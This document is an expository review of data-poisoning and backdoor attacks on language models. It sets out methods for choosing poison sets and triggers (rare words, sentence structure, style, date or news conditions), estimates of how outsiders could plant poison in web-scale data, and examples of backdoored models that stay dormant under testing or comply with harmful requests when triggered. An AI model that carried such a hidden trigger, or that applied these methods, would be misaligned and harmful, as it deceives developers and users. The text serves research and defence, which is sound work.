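# Data poisoning attacks on large language models: how they are specified, classified and compared

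## What it means to poison a language model's training data

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker alters or adds training examples, the model's owner trains on them without noticing, and the finished model behaves as the attacker wanted on at least some inputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, are vulnerable because their developers train them on far more text than anyone could read. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that while ordinary computer security tries to keep outsiders away from a system, people who build datasets for neural networks routinely take in material from anonymous sources on the web.

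Language models are trained in several stages, and an attacker can target any of them. A training example takes a different form at each stage, so what it means to alter one also depends on the stage.

### The form of a training example

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. One example is a passage of ordinary text, such as a web page, a book chapter or a piece of code. Software cuts the passage into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. For a passage with tokens w₁, …, wₙ, training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) so as to reduce

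−Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁),

a sum that is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that really came next. Nobody attaches an answer to the passage, because the text supplies its own. An attacker at this stage plants text and hopes that the developer collects it.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset. Each example is a prompt paired with a response that a person or another model wrote. Developers usually compute the same sum over only the response tokens, so the model learns to produce that response when it meets that prompt. When the prompts are instructions of many different kinds, this is usually called instruction tuning. Older systems that sorted text into categories used simpler examples, each a sentence with one label from a short list, such as "positive" or "negative".

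Preference learning uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses to it, and a mark on the response that an annotator liked better. Developers use these pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate network, called a reward model, to score preferred responses above rejected ones. The language model then writes responses to prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with high scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. An attacker can poison a preference pair without writing any new text, because moving the mark to the other response reverses the preference used in training. Under RLHF,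 this tampering affects the language model only indirectly, through the reward model's scores.

### Poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection

Some poisoning attacks require no further action from the attacker after training. Goldblum and colleagues describe one on SpamBayes, an email filter that learns which words are typical of spam. The attacker puts many words from legitimate email into messages that enter the training set as spam. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to give high spam scores to whatever legitimate email the victims happen to receive.

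A backdoor needs a second step to take effect. The model learns a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Some researchers call backdoors trojans. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a research programme on the problem run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, stresses that they stay dormant through normal testing. A developer who checks the model only on ordinary inputs will not see the backdoor behaviour.

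Backdoors that come from altered training data are a subclass of data poisoning. Some poisoning, such as the SpamBayes attack, creates no backdoor. Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, list three origins of backdoors: poisoned data, a modified training procedure, and direct editing of the weights. A network whose weights someone edited by hand can therefore have a backdoor even if none of its training data was poisoned. A trigger-like weakness also does not prove that there was an attacker. The IARPA programme found that models often learn exploitable shortcuts on their own, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" trojans.

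Prompt injection can have results that look the same as those of data poisoning, but it changes the text given to the model, not the model's weights. For example, an assistant answering a question might read a hotel's web page that contains a line telling AI systems to recommend that hotel. If the assistant follows that instruction, the behaviour lasts only while the page is in its input. A backdoor trigger can be a nonsense word that contains no instruction, and a model that never trained on the poisoned examples would not be expected to react to it.

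Official taxonomies also distinguish poisoning from attacks on a model already in use. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on AI partly by the stage of a system's life at which they occur. The OECD, summarising that classification, lists poisoning separately from prompt injection, in which an attacker types an instruction to the model (direct) or places it in a document the model reads (indirect). Vassilev, in slides for NIST, likewise classes poisoning as a training-time attack and instructing the model to give wrong answers as an attack on a model already in use.

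*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) discusses an attack that its inventors named "virtual prompt injection", which is data poisoning despite its name. The attacker poisons instruction-tuning data so that the trained model later answers as if someone had added a malicious instruction to the prompt. The prompt itself is unchanged, and the behaviour comes from the model's weights.

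### From stop signs to generated text

Attacks on the training data of spam filters are older than modern neural networks, but most of the vocabulary of language-model poisoning comes from a line of work that began with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), a study of image classifiers. *BadNets* describes a user who cannot afford to train a network and hires a contractor to do it. The contractor returns a network that scores well on the user's own test images but misclassifies images that contain a secret mark.

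Gu and colleagues poisoned the training data of a US traffic-sign detector by adding copies of images with a mark pasted on the signs and labelling the marked stop signs as speed limits. The mark was a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. All three resulting networks classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained on unpoisoned data. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

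Text needed a different kind of mark, so Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, used five rare strings as triggers, of which "cf" became the best known. They tested these in classifiers built on BERT, a Google language model that developers commonly adapted for classification. A common word such as "the" would be a poor trigger because it would set off the behaviour on unrelated text and reveal the attack, and because later training on clean text would probably overwrite what the model had learned about it.

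The attacker here publishes a pretrained model, and the victim downloads it and fine-tunes it on clean data. In one example from the paper, the classifier gave a scathing film review a 0.10% chance of being positive. Inserting the trigger "cf" into the phrase "a lifeless movie" raised that to 100%. When the attacker knew the victim's fine-tuning data, the triggers made the classifier label every negative test sentence as positive. On sentences without triggers, the poisoned models' accuracy was between 91.5% and 93.1%, depending on the method, compared with 92.9% for the clean model.

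These attacks tied a trigger to a label, which assumes that the attacker can guess what labels the victim will use. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, and Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, removed that assumption by training models to turn any input containing the trigger into one fixed internal representation. Any classifier the victim later builds on such a model receives the same representation each time the trigger appears, so it tends to return the same label. The attacker no longer has to know the labels, although a classification task still has a list of them.

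Reese and colleagues date the IARPA programme's work on large language models to the February 2023 release of Meta's LLaMA, one of the first such models whose weights researchers could obtain. Success is easy to define for an attack on a classifier: the output is either the label the attacker chose (a targeted attack) or any label other than the right one (an untargeted attack). A generative model's output can name a product, insult the reader or favour a political party, and a question such as where to stay in Lisbon has no single right answer for an attack to change. Fendley and colleagues therefore judged the terms inherited from classification inadequate for generative models.

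### Words that changed their meaning

The plainest case is "stealthy", which two papers contrasted by Fendley and colleagues use differently. Qi and colleagues used an unusual sentence structure as the trigger, and by "stealthy" they meant that the poisoned text was hard to detect. In the 2021 paper by Shen and colleagues, according to the review by Fendley and colleagues, the word meant that the attacker poisoned only a small fraction of the data.

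Shen and colleagues define stealthiness by the percentage of the text that the triggers take up. One nonsense word in a hundred-word review would do well on this measure, however strange it looked to a reader and however many training examples contained it. The term "stealthiness" has had at least three meanings: that the triggers take up little of the text, that they look normal to a reader, and that few training examples contain them. An attack can meet any one of these while failing the other two.

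Some evidence suggests that the disagreement is about more than wording. Tajalli and colleagues ran ten attacks on image classifiers and measured the traces each left in the image, the network's internal representations and its weights. Attacks that barely altered the image could still leave conspicuous traces inside the network, and no family of attacks was inconspicuous in all three places. The study did not cover language models, but it gives a good reason to ask what an attack is hidden from whenever someone calls it stealthy.

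The meaning of "BadNet" changed similarly. In 2017 it meant a network with a backdoor, supplied by a dishonest contractor. Kurita and colleagues used it for a simple training method that they compared with their own. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) uses it for altering a text dataset by inserting rare tokens and changing the label.

Researchers use "poisoning" in two senses, which give the attacker different powers. In their review, Fendley and colleagues write that some researchers use it to mean altering training data and leaving the victim to train on it. For others, the attacker may also control the training and then hand over a finished model, as in the work of Zhang and colleagues, where the attacker adds an extra training task. The review proposes calling it data poisoning when the attacker changes only the data, and model poisoning when the attacker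 changes the training procedure.

The review cites *BadNets* as its example of the strict, data-only sense, but the citation does not fit. The contractor in that paper may change anything, including the learning rate and the weights themselves, and in some experiments on handwritten digits Gu and colleagues had to adjust the training settings before the attack would work. The mistake is understandable, since they built their backdoors mainly by adding mislabelled images, and other authors had already described the attack as data-only. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), for example, uses the traffic-sign sticker from *BadNets* to illustrate an attacker who supplies poisoned data to a victim, who then trains the model. The distinction matters because a success rate reached by an attacker who could adjust the training settings is weak evidence about an attacker who can only plant text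 on a website.

### The 2025 review and its four specifications

Fendley and colleagues, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, wanted to give the field a common vocabulary. They searched the Semantic Scholar database for papers in computer science and linguistics from 2018 onwards. Each paper's title or abstract had to contain at least one term each for poisoning (such as "backdoor" or "trojan"), language models, and training. They screened titles and abstracts, then read the remaining papers in full. They kept 65 and planned to record 34 traits of each, including the amount of data poisoned, the stage of training under attack, and whether the attacker trained the model.

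The review includes any method that changes a language model's weights through pretraining or fine-tuning, whether the attacker alters the data or runs the training. A count over all 65 papers therefore mixes data poisoning with model poisoning. It also covers attacks on RLHF and on models that handle images as well as text. The review excludes attacks through the prompt, attacks on a finished model, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), and attacks on the software around a model. The reviewers acknowledge that their search terms may have missed papers that describe the same kind of attack under another name.

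From this material they drew four specifications, the choices that together define an attack:

- The poison set is the collection of data points, in training and at test time, on which the attacker carries out the attack.
- The trigger function is the operation that turns an ordinary input into one meant to activate the behaviour, and in training a label function goes with it and changes the answer.
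- The poison behaviour is the change in output that the attacker wants from the trained model.
- Deployment settles whether the attacker controls only data or also the training, and whether activating the behaviour takes a trigger at all.

The notation is short. A dataset consists of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y the answer that goes with it. Write T for the trigger function, which maps inputs to inputs, and L for the label function, which maps answers to answers. Poisoning one training example is then the operation

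P(x, y) = (T(x), L(y)).

The attacker may change the answer alone, in which case T(x) = x, or the input alone, in which case L(y) = y.

The formula comes from classification, where every input has one separate label. It suits supervised fine-tuning well, with the prompt as x and the response as y. In pretraining, x is the text so far and y is the text that follows. Both come from the same passage, so an attacker who edits it may change both at once. For a preference pair, it is natural to treat the prompt as x and the two responses with their ranking as y, so L can be as small a change as reversing the ranking.

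### A running example: the travel assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 prompt-response pairs to help people plan trips. Most of the pairs are general instructions, and 2,000 are travel questions. An attacker alters 200 of those 2,000, which is 10% of the travel questions and 0.2% of the whole set.

One of the 200 examples originally contained a question about where to stay in Lisbon for three nights and a response suggesting a guesthouse near the river. The attacker's T adds "I am bringing my green umbrella." to the end of the question, and L replaces the name of the guesthouse with "Hotel Quillmere", a hotel that does not exist. The attacker makes the same two changes to the other 199 examples, whatever city they concern.

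| Specification | The travel assistant |
|---|---|
| Poison set | In training, the 200 altered travel questions with their answers; at test time, the travel questions on which the attacker wants to activate the behaviour |
| Trigger function | T adds the umbrella sentence to the question; in training, L also puts the Hotel Quillmere into the answer |
| Poison behaviour | The assistant recommends the Hotel Quillmere |
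| Deployment | Data poisoning: the attacker controls the 200 examples and the company runs the training; activation requires the umbrella sentence |

The 1,800 travel questions that the attacker left alone matter as much as the 200. They train the model to answer travel questions normally, so that only the umbrella sentence reliably predicts the invented hotel. If the attack works, the company's own test questions will reveal nothing unusual, but the model will mention the Hotel Quillmere to a customer who happens to use the umbrella sentence.

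It is harder to predict how the model would respond to a request for a soup recipe that ends with the umbrella sentence, because the training set has no example of that combination. The model might ignore the sentence and give a recipe, or it might recommend a hotel.

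## The poison set: which examples the attacker changes or adds

The attacker on the travel assistant must choose which of the company's 100,000 examples to add the umbrella sentence to. These examples form the training part of the poison set. Fendley and colleagues distinguish two ways of choosing them. A concrete poison set contains the examples whose input matches a fixed string, such as every question with the word "Lisbon" in it. A meta-function poison set contains the examples whose input passes a test for a concept, such as every question that discusses politics.

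Selecting examples by keyword and selecting them by meaning lead to different errors. A search for "Lisbon" picks up a question about the Treaty of Lisbon and misses one about hotels in "the Portuguese capital". A test for "asks where to stay in Lisbon" could get both right, but which questions pass depends on the person or program that applies it. Two researchers who use different classifiers to find "political" questions will have different poison sets under the same description.

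Fendley and colleagues define a meta-function poison set as *all* the data points that pass the test. In the travel example, 2,000 questions pass the test "is about travel", but the attacker alters only 200 of them. It is simpler to call the examples that pass the test eligible, and only the altered ones the poison set. The attacker might choose these at random or look for the most influential examples, as Zeng and colleagues do in a method the review describes.

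### The training part and the test part

The poison set also has a test part, because the attack would be of little use if the assistant recommended the Hotel Quillmere only in reply to the 200 questions it had trained on. Researchers also need test questions to calculate the success rate, which is the share of those questions on which the attack works. For this attack, they might hold back 300 travel questions from training, add the umbrella sentence to each, and count how many answers name the hotel.

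When an attack has a trigger, the inputs that should activate the behaviour are distinguished mainly by the trigger. Without one, they are distinguished only by the choice of test inputs. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (Halloran and Bhatt, 2026) calls trigger-less attacks "poison injection attacks". The attacker adds harmful examples that contain no trigger, and the trained model becomes more likely to comply with malicious requests in general. The test inputs for such an attack are therefore malicious requests of any kind.

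### Adding, replacing and removing examples

The review describes the poison set as "a subset of the original clean dataset". That fits the travel assistant, whose 200 examples existed before the attacker changed them, but it does not fit most attacks on web data. For example, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) created documents that were not in the clean corpus and added them to the pretraining data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters from a public-domain text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens.

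The definition needs an amendment. Let D be the clean training data and D′ the data on which the victim actually trains. Then

D′ = (D \ R) ∪ A,

where R holds the examples the attacker takes out and A holds those the attacker puts in. If R is empty, the attack is an insertion. If A is empty, it is a deletion. In a substitution, every example in R has an altered version in A. The training part of the poison set is then R and A together. Both should count duplicates, since an attacker who plants the same page 250 times has added 250 examples.

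The review's formula P(x, y) = (T(x), L(y)) describes replacing an example in the dataset with a modified version. An inserted document doesn't replace anything, although an attacker can create it by applying T to a text from elsewhere. The formula also doesn't describe deletion, which leaves no modified version in the dataset.

Researchers who study provable defences already count this way. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) measure an attack by the number of examples that are in only one of the two datasets. Altering an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. The attack on the travel assistant therefore has size 400, whereas an attack that added 200 new examples would have size 200.

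Levine and Feizi count this way because of how their defence works. It assigns each training example to one of many parts by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, trains a separate classifier on each part, and takes a vote among the classifiers. An insertion or deletion changes one part, and so at most one vote. An altered example may land in a different part from the original, which can change two votes. An answer that wins by 21 votes is therefore guaranteed to survive any ten insertions or deletions, but only five alterations. They tested the method on image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, at least half of the test images had a guarantee against up to nine insertions or deletions.

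It is less clear how much it matters to the attacker whether poisoned examples are inserted or substituted for clean ones. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) compared the two on images of handwritten digits and found substitution slightly more effective. The experiment removed clean examples at random, and an attacker who removed the most important ones might do better.

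### Deletion and ordinary filtering

Fendley and colleagues call deletion understudied because almost all published attacks insert or substitute. They count both removing content from within an example and removing whole examples as deletion. Under the amended definition, only removing whole examples is deletion, while removing content from within an example is a substitution that leaves a shorter text.

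Attacks that remove examples are probably neglected partly because they require more access. A stranger can publish a web page but usually cannot take someone else's page out of a training set. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) lists "training data reduction" as a class of attack and notes that it usually takes an insider or a supplier. Its example is a participant in a joint project on a legal model who withholds every document about one statute. The model is expected to make more errors and answer "I don't know" more often on that area of law, rather than learn a new false behaviour. An attacker who deleted every example that mentions the riverside guesthouse might stop the assistant recommending it, but the deletion could not make the assistant recommend the Quillmere.

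An attacker can also use removal to create an effect like a backdoor's, without inserting a trigger into any example. *Rapid Poison* (2026) reports an attack on a classifier that screens prompts for harmful requests. The attacker strips a concept, such as references to Harry Potter, out of the unsafe training examples. The classifier learns to treat the concept's absence as a sign of danger, so it can miss a harmful prompt that contains the concept. This attack removes content from within examples and targets a classifier, so it does not show how well removing whole examples would work against a model that generates text.

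Deletion can also come after training. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a survey of methods for removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, describes an attacker who plants harmful examples along with "camouflage" examples that hide their effect. Once the developer removes the influence of the camouflage examples, the model misclassifies the input the attacker chose. Some later definitions still omit deletion. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) describes poisoning as "modifying or adding data", and *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as injecting malicious samples.

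Developers delete far more data than an attacker could. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed web pages with planted comments through the filters used to build Dolma 3, a public pretraining dataset. Rules about length, repetition and blocked sites kept 28.8% of the pages. An English filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that remained, so about 5.5% of the original pages passed all three stages.

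In the notation above, each of these filters makes R large and leaves A empty, as a malicious deletion does. If an insider at the travel company added the websites of rival hotels to the list of blocked sites, the resulting dataset would look like the product of one more filtering rule. The insider's purpose makes the change an attack, and nobody can infer that purpose from the data.

### What an outsider can reach

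Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that a very large literature assumes the attacker can alter the training data. They checked whether an outsider could.

Some large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and choose what later users download from it. This is a restricted kind of substitution, because the new owner can change the images but not the captions or the list of addresses. Carlini and colleagues bought lapsed domains listed in ten datasets and recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their server returned only error messages, so they did not alter anyone's data.

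That demonstrates access, but the price is an estimate. Based on domain listings, controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60 a year. To test the effect, the researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

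Carlini and colleagues studied how an attacker could poison text training data through Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots that developers use for training. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit made shortly before a snapshot may stay in it permanently. They estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles, and into between 0.95% and 25.3% of articles in the other languages they studied. They said that blocks and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below those figures.

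The effect on a language model depends on how much of its training data comes from Wikipedia. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) reports that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of the training set of OLMo, an open language model, so poisoning 6.5% of that portion would affect at most about 0.28% of the training set. Graf and colleagues report a share of 0.067% of documents for Dolma 3, which by the same calculation gives about 0.004%. The datasets differ, and the two shares may be measured in different units, but the gap is wide enough that the 6.5% means little by itself.

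Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections, which are spread across the web. They found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 crawled pages. Text-extraction software kept 71.9% of the comments they planted, and about 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters. Multiplying these three rates gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt to plant a comment on a random page gets it into the training data. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts to place 250 documents, which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

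Graf and colleagues simulated all of this by swapping text into stored copies of pages. They posted nothing on live sites, where protection against automated comments might lower the figure, and they used the filters of only one dataset. Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but they proved unusable for poisoning because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers extract.

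There is much less evidence about fine-tuning data. *Data Security in Large Language Models* notes that developers who collect examples from outside users give attackers a chance to supply poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues mention that developers often buy data from contractors, whom attackers could infiltrate, but concede that the feasibility of this is "less well studied". What an attacker can change also depends on their role. Someone who contributes whole prompt-response pairs chooses both the input and the answer, whereas a paid annotator who ranks two responses can change only the ranking.

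One defence against the purchase of lapsed domains involves deleting examples from the dataset. Six of the datasets now publish a digital fingerprint of each original image, so that users can discard any image that has changed. Carlini and colleagues checked a dataset of 3.3 million images and found 2.9 million still online, of which only 1.1 million matched their originals. An image can fail the check simply because it was resized or re-encoded. Users who apply the check would discard 1.8 million images that are still online to exclude at most a handful of malicious ones.

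### When the effect spreads beyond the poison set

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write roughly 6,000 questions on six topics in US politics, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on only the left-leaning or only the right-leaning answers on a single topic, and tested the models on all six topics. GPT-4 scored each response as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (1), and they averaged the scores to measure the model's slant.

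GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race also gave strongly right-leaning answers about science. Chen and colleagues had removed training questions that touched on any of the other five topics, so direct overlap is an unlikely explanation. The shift also appeared on the political compass test, which has 62 questions written by people and a different scoring method. This suggests that the models had not merely picked up phrases that GPT-4 associates with one party.

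Fendley and colleagues summarise the result as needing only 100 to 500 slanted responses, but the main experiments used 1,000. The smaller numbers come from a follow-up that trained only Llama-2-7B, on answers about gender and sexuality. In that follow-up, 100 left-leaning examples pushed the model's score close to −1 on economics and race and to about −0.7 on immigration. The same number of right-leaning examples moved the score clearly on economics and race but hardly at all on immigration.

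In that follow-up, the slanted examples also made up the entire fine-tuning set, whereas an attacker who slips a few examples into someone else's data controls only a small part of it. In a further experiment that was closer to poisoning, Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 slanted examples into 52,000 general instructions, about 2% of the total, and the model's slant still shifted substantially. They describe all of this as work in controlled settings, not as a reconstruction of a real attack.

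These results make it hard to say what the poison set is at test time. The review's notation divides one poison set into training and test data, which suggests that the same criterion defines both. For a model trained on slanted answers about gender, the test data would then be new questions about gender. A slanted answer about immigration would be spillover, meaning poison behaviour on an input where the attacker did not want it. But an attacker who wanted to shift the model's politics as a whole would count the same answer as a success.

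The training part and the test part need separate criteria. In this case the training criterion might be "discusses gender or sexuality" and the test criterion "discusses US politics". Researchers should state the test criterion before they look at the results. If they defined the test part as every input on which the behaviour appears, every attack would have a success rate of 100%.

A developer who discovers the poisoned examples can work out the training criterion from them, but not the attacker's aim. A developer who then checked the model only on questions about gender would miss the slanted answers about science.

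## The trigger function: what in an input activates the behaviour

After picking 200 travel questions, the attacker must choose a trigger function T to change them. Fendley and colleagues divide trigger functions into concrete triggers, which apply a fixed operation to the text, and meta-triggers, which rewrite the text so that it passes a test for a concept, such as "sounds like the Bible". They also allow an identity trigger, which leaves the input unchanged.

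### Fixed strings

A concrete trigger inserts, deletes or replaces a string. The umbrella sentence in the travel example is an insertion. A replacement could change "hotel" to "hostelry", and a deletion could remove the question mark. The deletion would be a poor trigger, because many customers leave out question marks and would activate the behaviour by accident.

Concrete triggers are simple to make, and researchers still use them as standard tests. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* tests its defence against rare words, a fixed four-token phrase and an unusual sentence structure. Rare words are also easy to spot. ONION, a defence that Fendley and colleagues describe, looks for words whose removal makes a prompt more fluent. It can catch a stray "cf", but a well-formed trigger sentence contains far fewer such words.

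### Sentence structure, style and topic

Qi and colleagues (2021) used a meta-trigger, an unusual sentence structure. In an example that Fendley and colleagues quote, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". The meaning is much the same and no word looks out of place, but the sentence now opens with a subordinate clause. Fendley and colleagues call this a "semantic" trigger, which is confusing because the rewriting is meant to preserve the meaning.

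Researchers write the structure as S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains as a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase, a verb phrase and a full stop. A paraphrasing network rewrites each input to fit this structure. *Invisible Textual Backdoor Attacks based on Dual-Trigger* (2024) chose it because it was the rarest of the twenty most common structures, which helps the model tell poisoned examples from clean ones. It is still ordinary English, and a customer could easily write "When I get to Lisbon, I need a hotel."

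Other attacks change the style, using a network that rewrites text to sound like the Bible or like poetry. Chan, Tay and colleagues changed the topic. In *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder* (2020), they trained one network to turn a restaurant review into a vector z and another to turn vectors back into sentences. They then averaged the vectors of all training reviews containing the word "waitress" to get a vector δ for the concept. The trigger function mixes the two,

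z′ = (z + λδ) / ‖z + λδ‖,

where λ sets how strongly the concept comes through, and the second network writes out the sentence for z′. "Staff is great!" became "Our waitress was so very good!" Chan and colleagues relabelled such positive reviews as negative, and the attack worked on three kinds of classifier with as little as 1% poisoned data.

This kind of rewriting can lose the original content. It turned "Best Chinese food on town" into a sentence about an attentive waitress, so the method would not suit an attacker who needs the customer's question to keep its meaning. Human raters found 61% of the sentences rewritten for the concept "waitress" natural, compared with 96% of the originals. For a second concept, "Asian", the figure was 29%.

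Many of the waitress sentences contain the word "waitress", so the classifiers may have learned only a one-word trigger. The "Asian" sentences are better evidence that a model can learn a concept, because many of them contain related words such as "Thai" instead of "Asian". The labels "concrete" and "meta" describe how the attacker made the trigger, and the model may have learned something simpler.

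### Leaving the input unchanged

With an identity trigger, T(x) = x, so the attacker leaves the input unchanged and alters only the answer. Label-flipping attacks work this way. For example, the attacker might keep the question "Where should I stay in Lisbon?" but change its answer to recommend the Hotel Quillmere. The attacker hopes that the trained model will then mention the hotel when users ask ordinary questions about Lisbon.

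Under some definitions, "Lisbon" is the trigger here. *Trojans in Large Language Models of Code* (2024), for example, allows a trigger to be something already present in the input. Under the review's scheme, the trigger is the identity function, and the condition "contains the word Lisbon" defines the poison set. Both describe the same attack. The first description identifies what the model reacts to, while the review's makes it clear that nobody has to alter a question to activate the behaviour.

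The attacker can also use one trigger in training and another at test time, so T needs two versions, T_train and T_test. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) wanted a sentiment classifier to label any review that mentioned "James Bond: No Time to Die" as positive. If they had added negative sentences about the film with positive labels, a victim who noticed the effect could have found them all by searching the training data for the title. They instead wrote poisoned examples that had no token in common with the title, such as "J flows brilliant is great".

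To find examples that would work, they treated the attack as one optimisation problem inside another. The attacker looks for the poisoned examples D_p that minimise

L_adv(θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ L_train(D ∪ D_p; θ).

Here D is the clean data, θ* denotes the victim's final weights, and L_adv is small when those weights produce the error the attacker wants. Solving this exactly would mean training a new model for every candidate, so they estimated the effect of a single training step instead. They began with sentences that contained the title and replaced tokens one at a time until none of the title's tokens remained.

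Adding 50 of these concealed examples to a training set of 67,439 made the classifier label 49% of negative test sentences about the film as positive. With 50 examples that contained the title, the figure was 100%. Accuracy on ordinary reviews fell by at most 0.1 percentage points in either case. Concealment roughly halved the success rate, but it ruled out the easiest way to find the poisoned examples, which is to search for the title. The attacker does not need to do anything at test time, because people who review the film will type its title themselves.

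### Triggers in the instruction

The prompt of an instruction-tuned model often consists of an instruction, such as "Is this film review positive?", and a text to apply it to. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared triggers placed in the instruction with triggers placed in the text. They poisoned FLAN-T5, a Google model, on four classification datasets covering film reviews, hate speech, emotions in tweets and types of question. All the poisoned examples kept their correct labels. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four datasets.

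| Trigger | In the text | In the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 17.1% | 22.8% |
| Fixed sentence | 21.2% | 35.6% inserted; 65.6% as the whole instruction |
| Unusual sentence structure | 45.9% | 85.8% |
| Biblical style | 17.3% | 88.1% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that triggers in the instruction consistently do better than triggers in the text, and suggest that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to the instruction. Their figures suggest a narrower conclusion, that replacing the whole instruction matters more than the trigger's location alone. Replacing one word of the instruction with a synonym succeeded only 12.4% of the time, less often than any trigger they placed in the text. The fixed sentence gives the cleanest comparison because its wording stays the same wherever it is placed. Inserting it into the instruction instead of the text helped on just two of the four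 datasets, whereas using it as the whole instruction helped on all four.

The highest average, 95.4%, came from instructions that ChatGPT wrote. Xu and colleagues showed it six examples with the answers flipped and asked for the instruction most likely to produce those answers. An unpoisoned model that obeyed such an instruction might also give some wrong answers, so the figure may overstate the effect of the poisoning. An outsider also cannot activate this kind of trigger directly if a company writes the instruction and customers supply only the text.

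In Xu and colleagues' comparison, sentence structure did far better than rare words as a trigger, and style did about equally well. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024) gives a common ranking that differs from this result, with structure and style less effective than individual words. One possible reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues did not allow the attacker to change any labels. A ranking of triggers from one experimental setup may not hold in another.

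### Conditions of the request or of the world

Some triggers are requests that users make in ordinary use. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used conditions on the form of the reply: a length limit, a number of sentences or paragraphs, the French language, or the active voice. The attacker could add examples to a fine-tuning set but had no access to the model. In the main experiment, the poisoned model was meant to comply with harmful requests if the user also asked for a short answer, and refuse them otherwise.

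The training examples expressed the length limit in many ways, from "Give me a brief response" to "Keep your answer under 20 tokens", so that the model would learn the condition rather than one phrase. The share of harmful requests that GPT-3.5-turbo accepted rose from 15.4% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 57.5% at 1% and 92.9% at 5%. Without the length limit, this share stayed below 4% on all three models tested, even at a poison rate of 5%. The comparison does not show how a model would respond to a similar condition, such as a request for a reply in Spanish when the model was poisoned with French.

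He and colleagues also report that two earlier attacks never exceeded 57.2% in the same tests. Those attacks were designed around fixed triggers, but the tests varied the wording of the condition, so the low scores mainly show that a fixed trigger does not carry over to other phrasings.

A trigger can also be a condition of the world, such as a date or a news event. The model can detect such a condition only through the text it receives. In the 2024 sleeper-agents study, for example, the prompt included the year. Price and colleagues (2024) studied backdoors activated by news of events that happened after the model's training data ended. A developer who tested such a model only on older material would see nothing wrong, and users could later activate the behaviour just by pasting in the day's headlines. In the review's terms, this is an identity trigger at test time, because the attacker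 doesn't change anyone's input. Such a trigger is also hard for the model to recognise, because it has to distinguish new events from obscure or invented ones.

### Combining triggers

Common words make inconspicuous triggers, but they also appear by chance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Trojaning Language Models for Fun and Profit*, dealt with this by combining words with logical operators. An AND trigger requires both words, an OR trigger at least one, and an XOR trigger exactly one. In one example, a prompt about solar eclipses contains the words "frozen" and "forest", and the model replies with insults.

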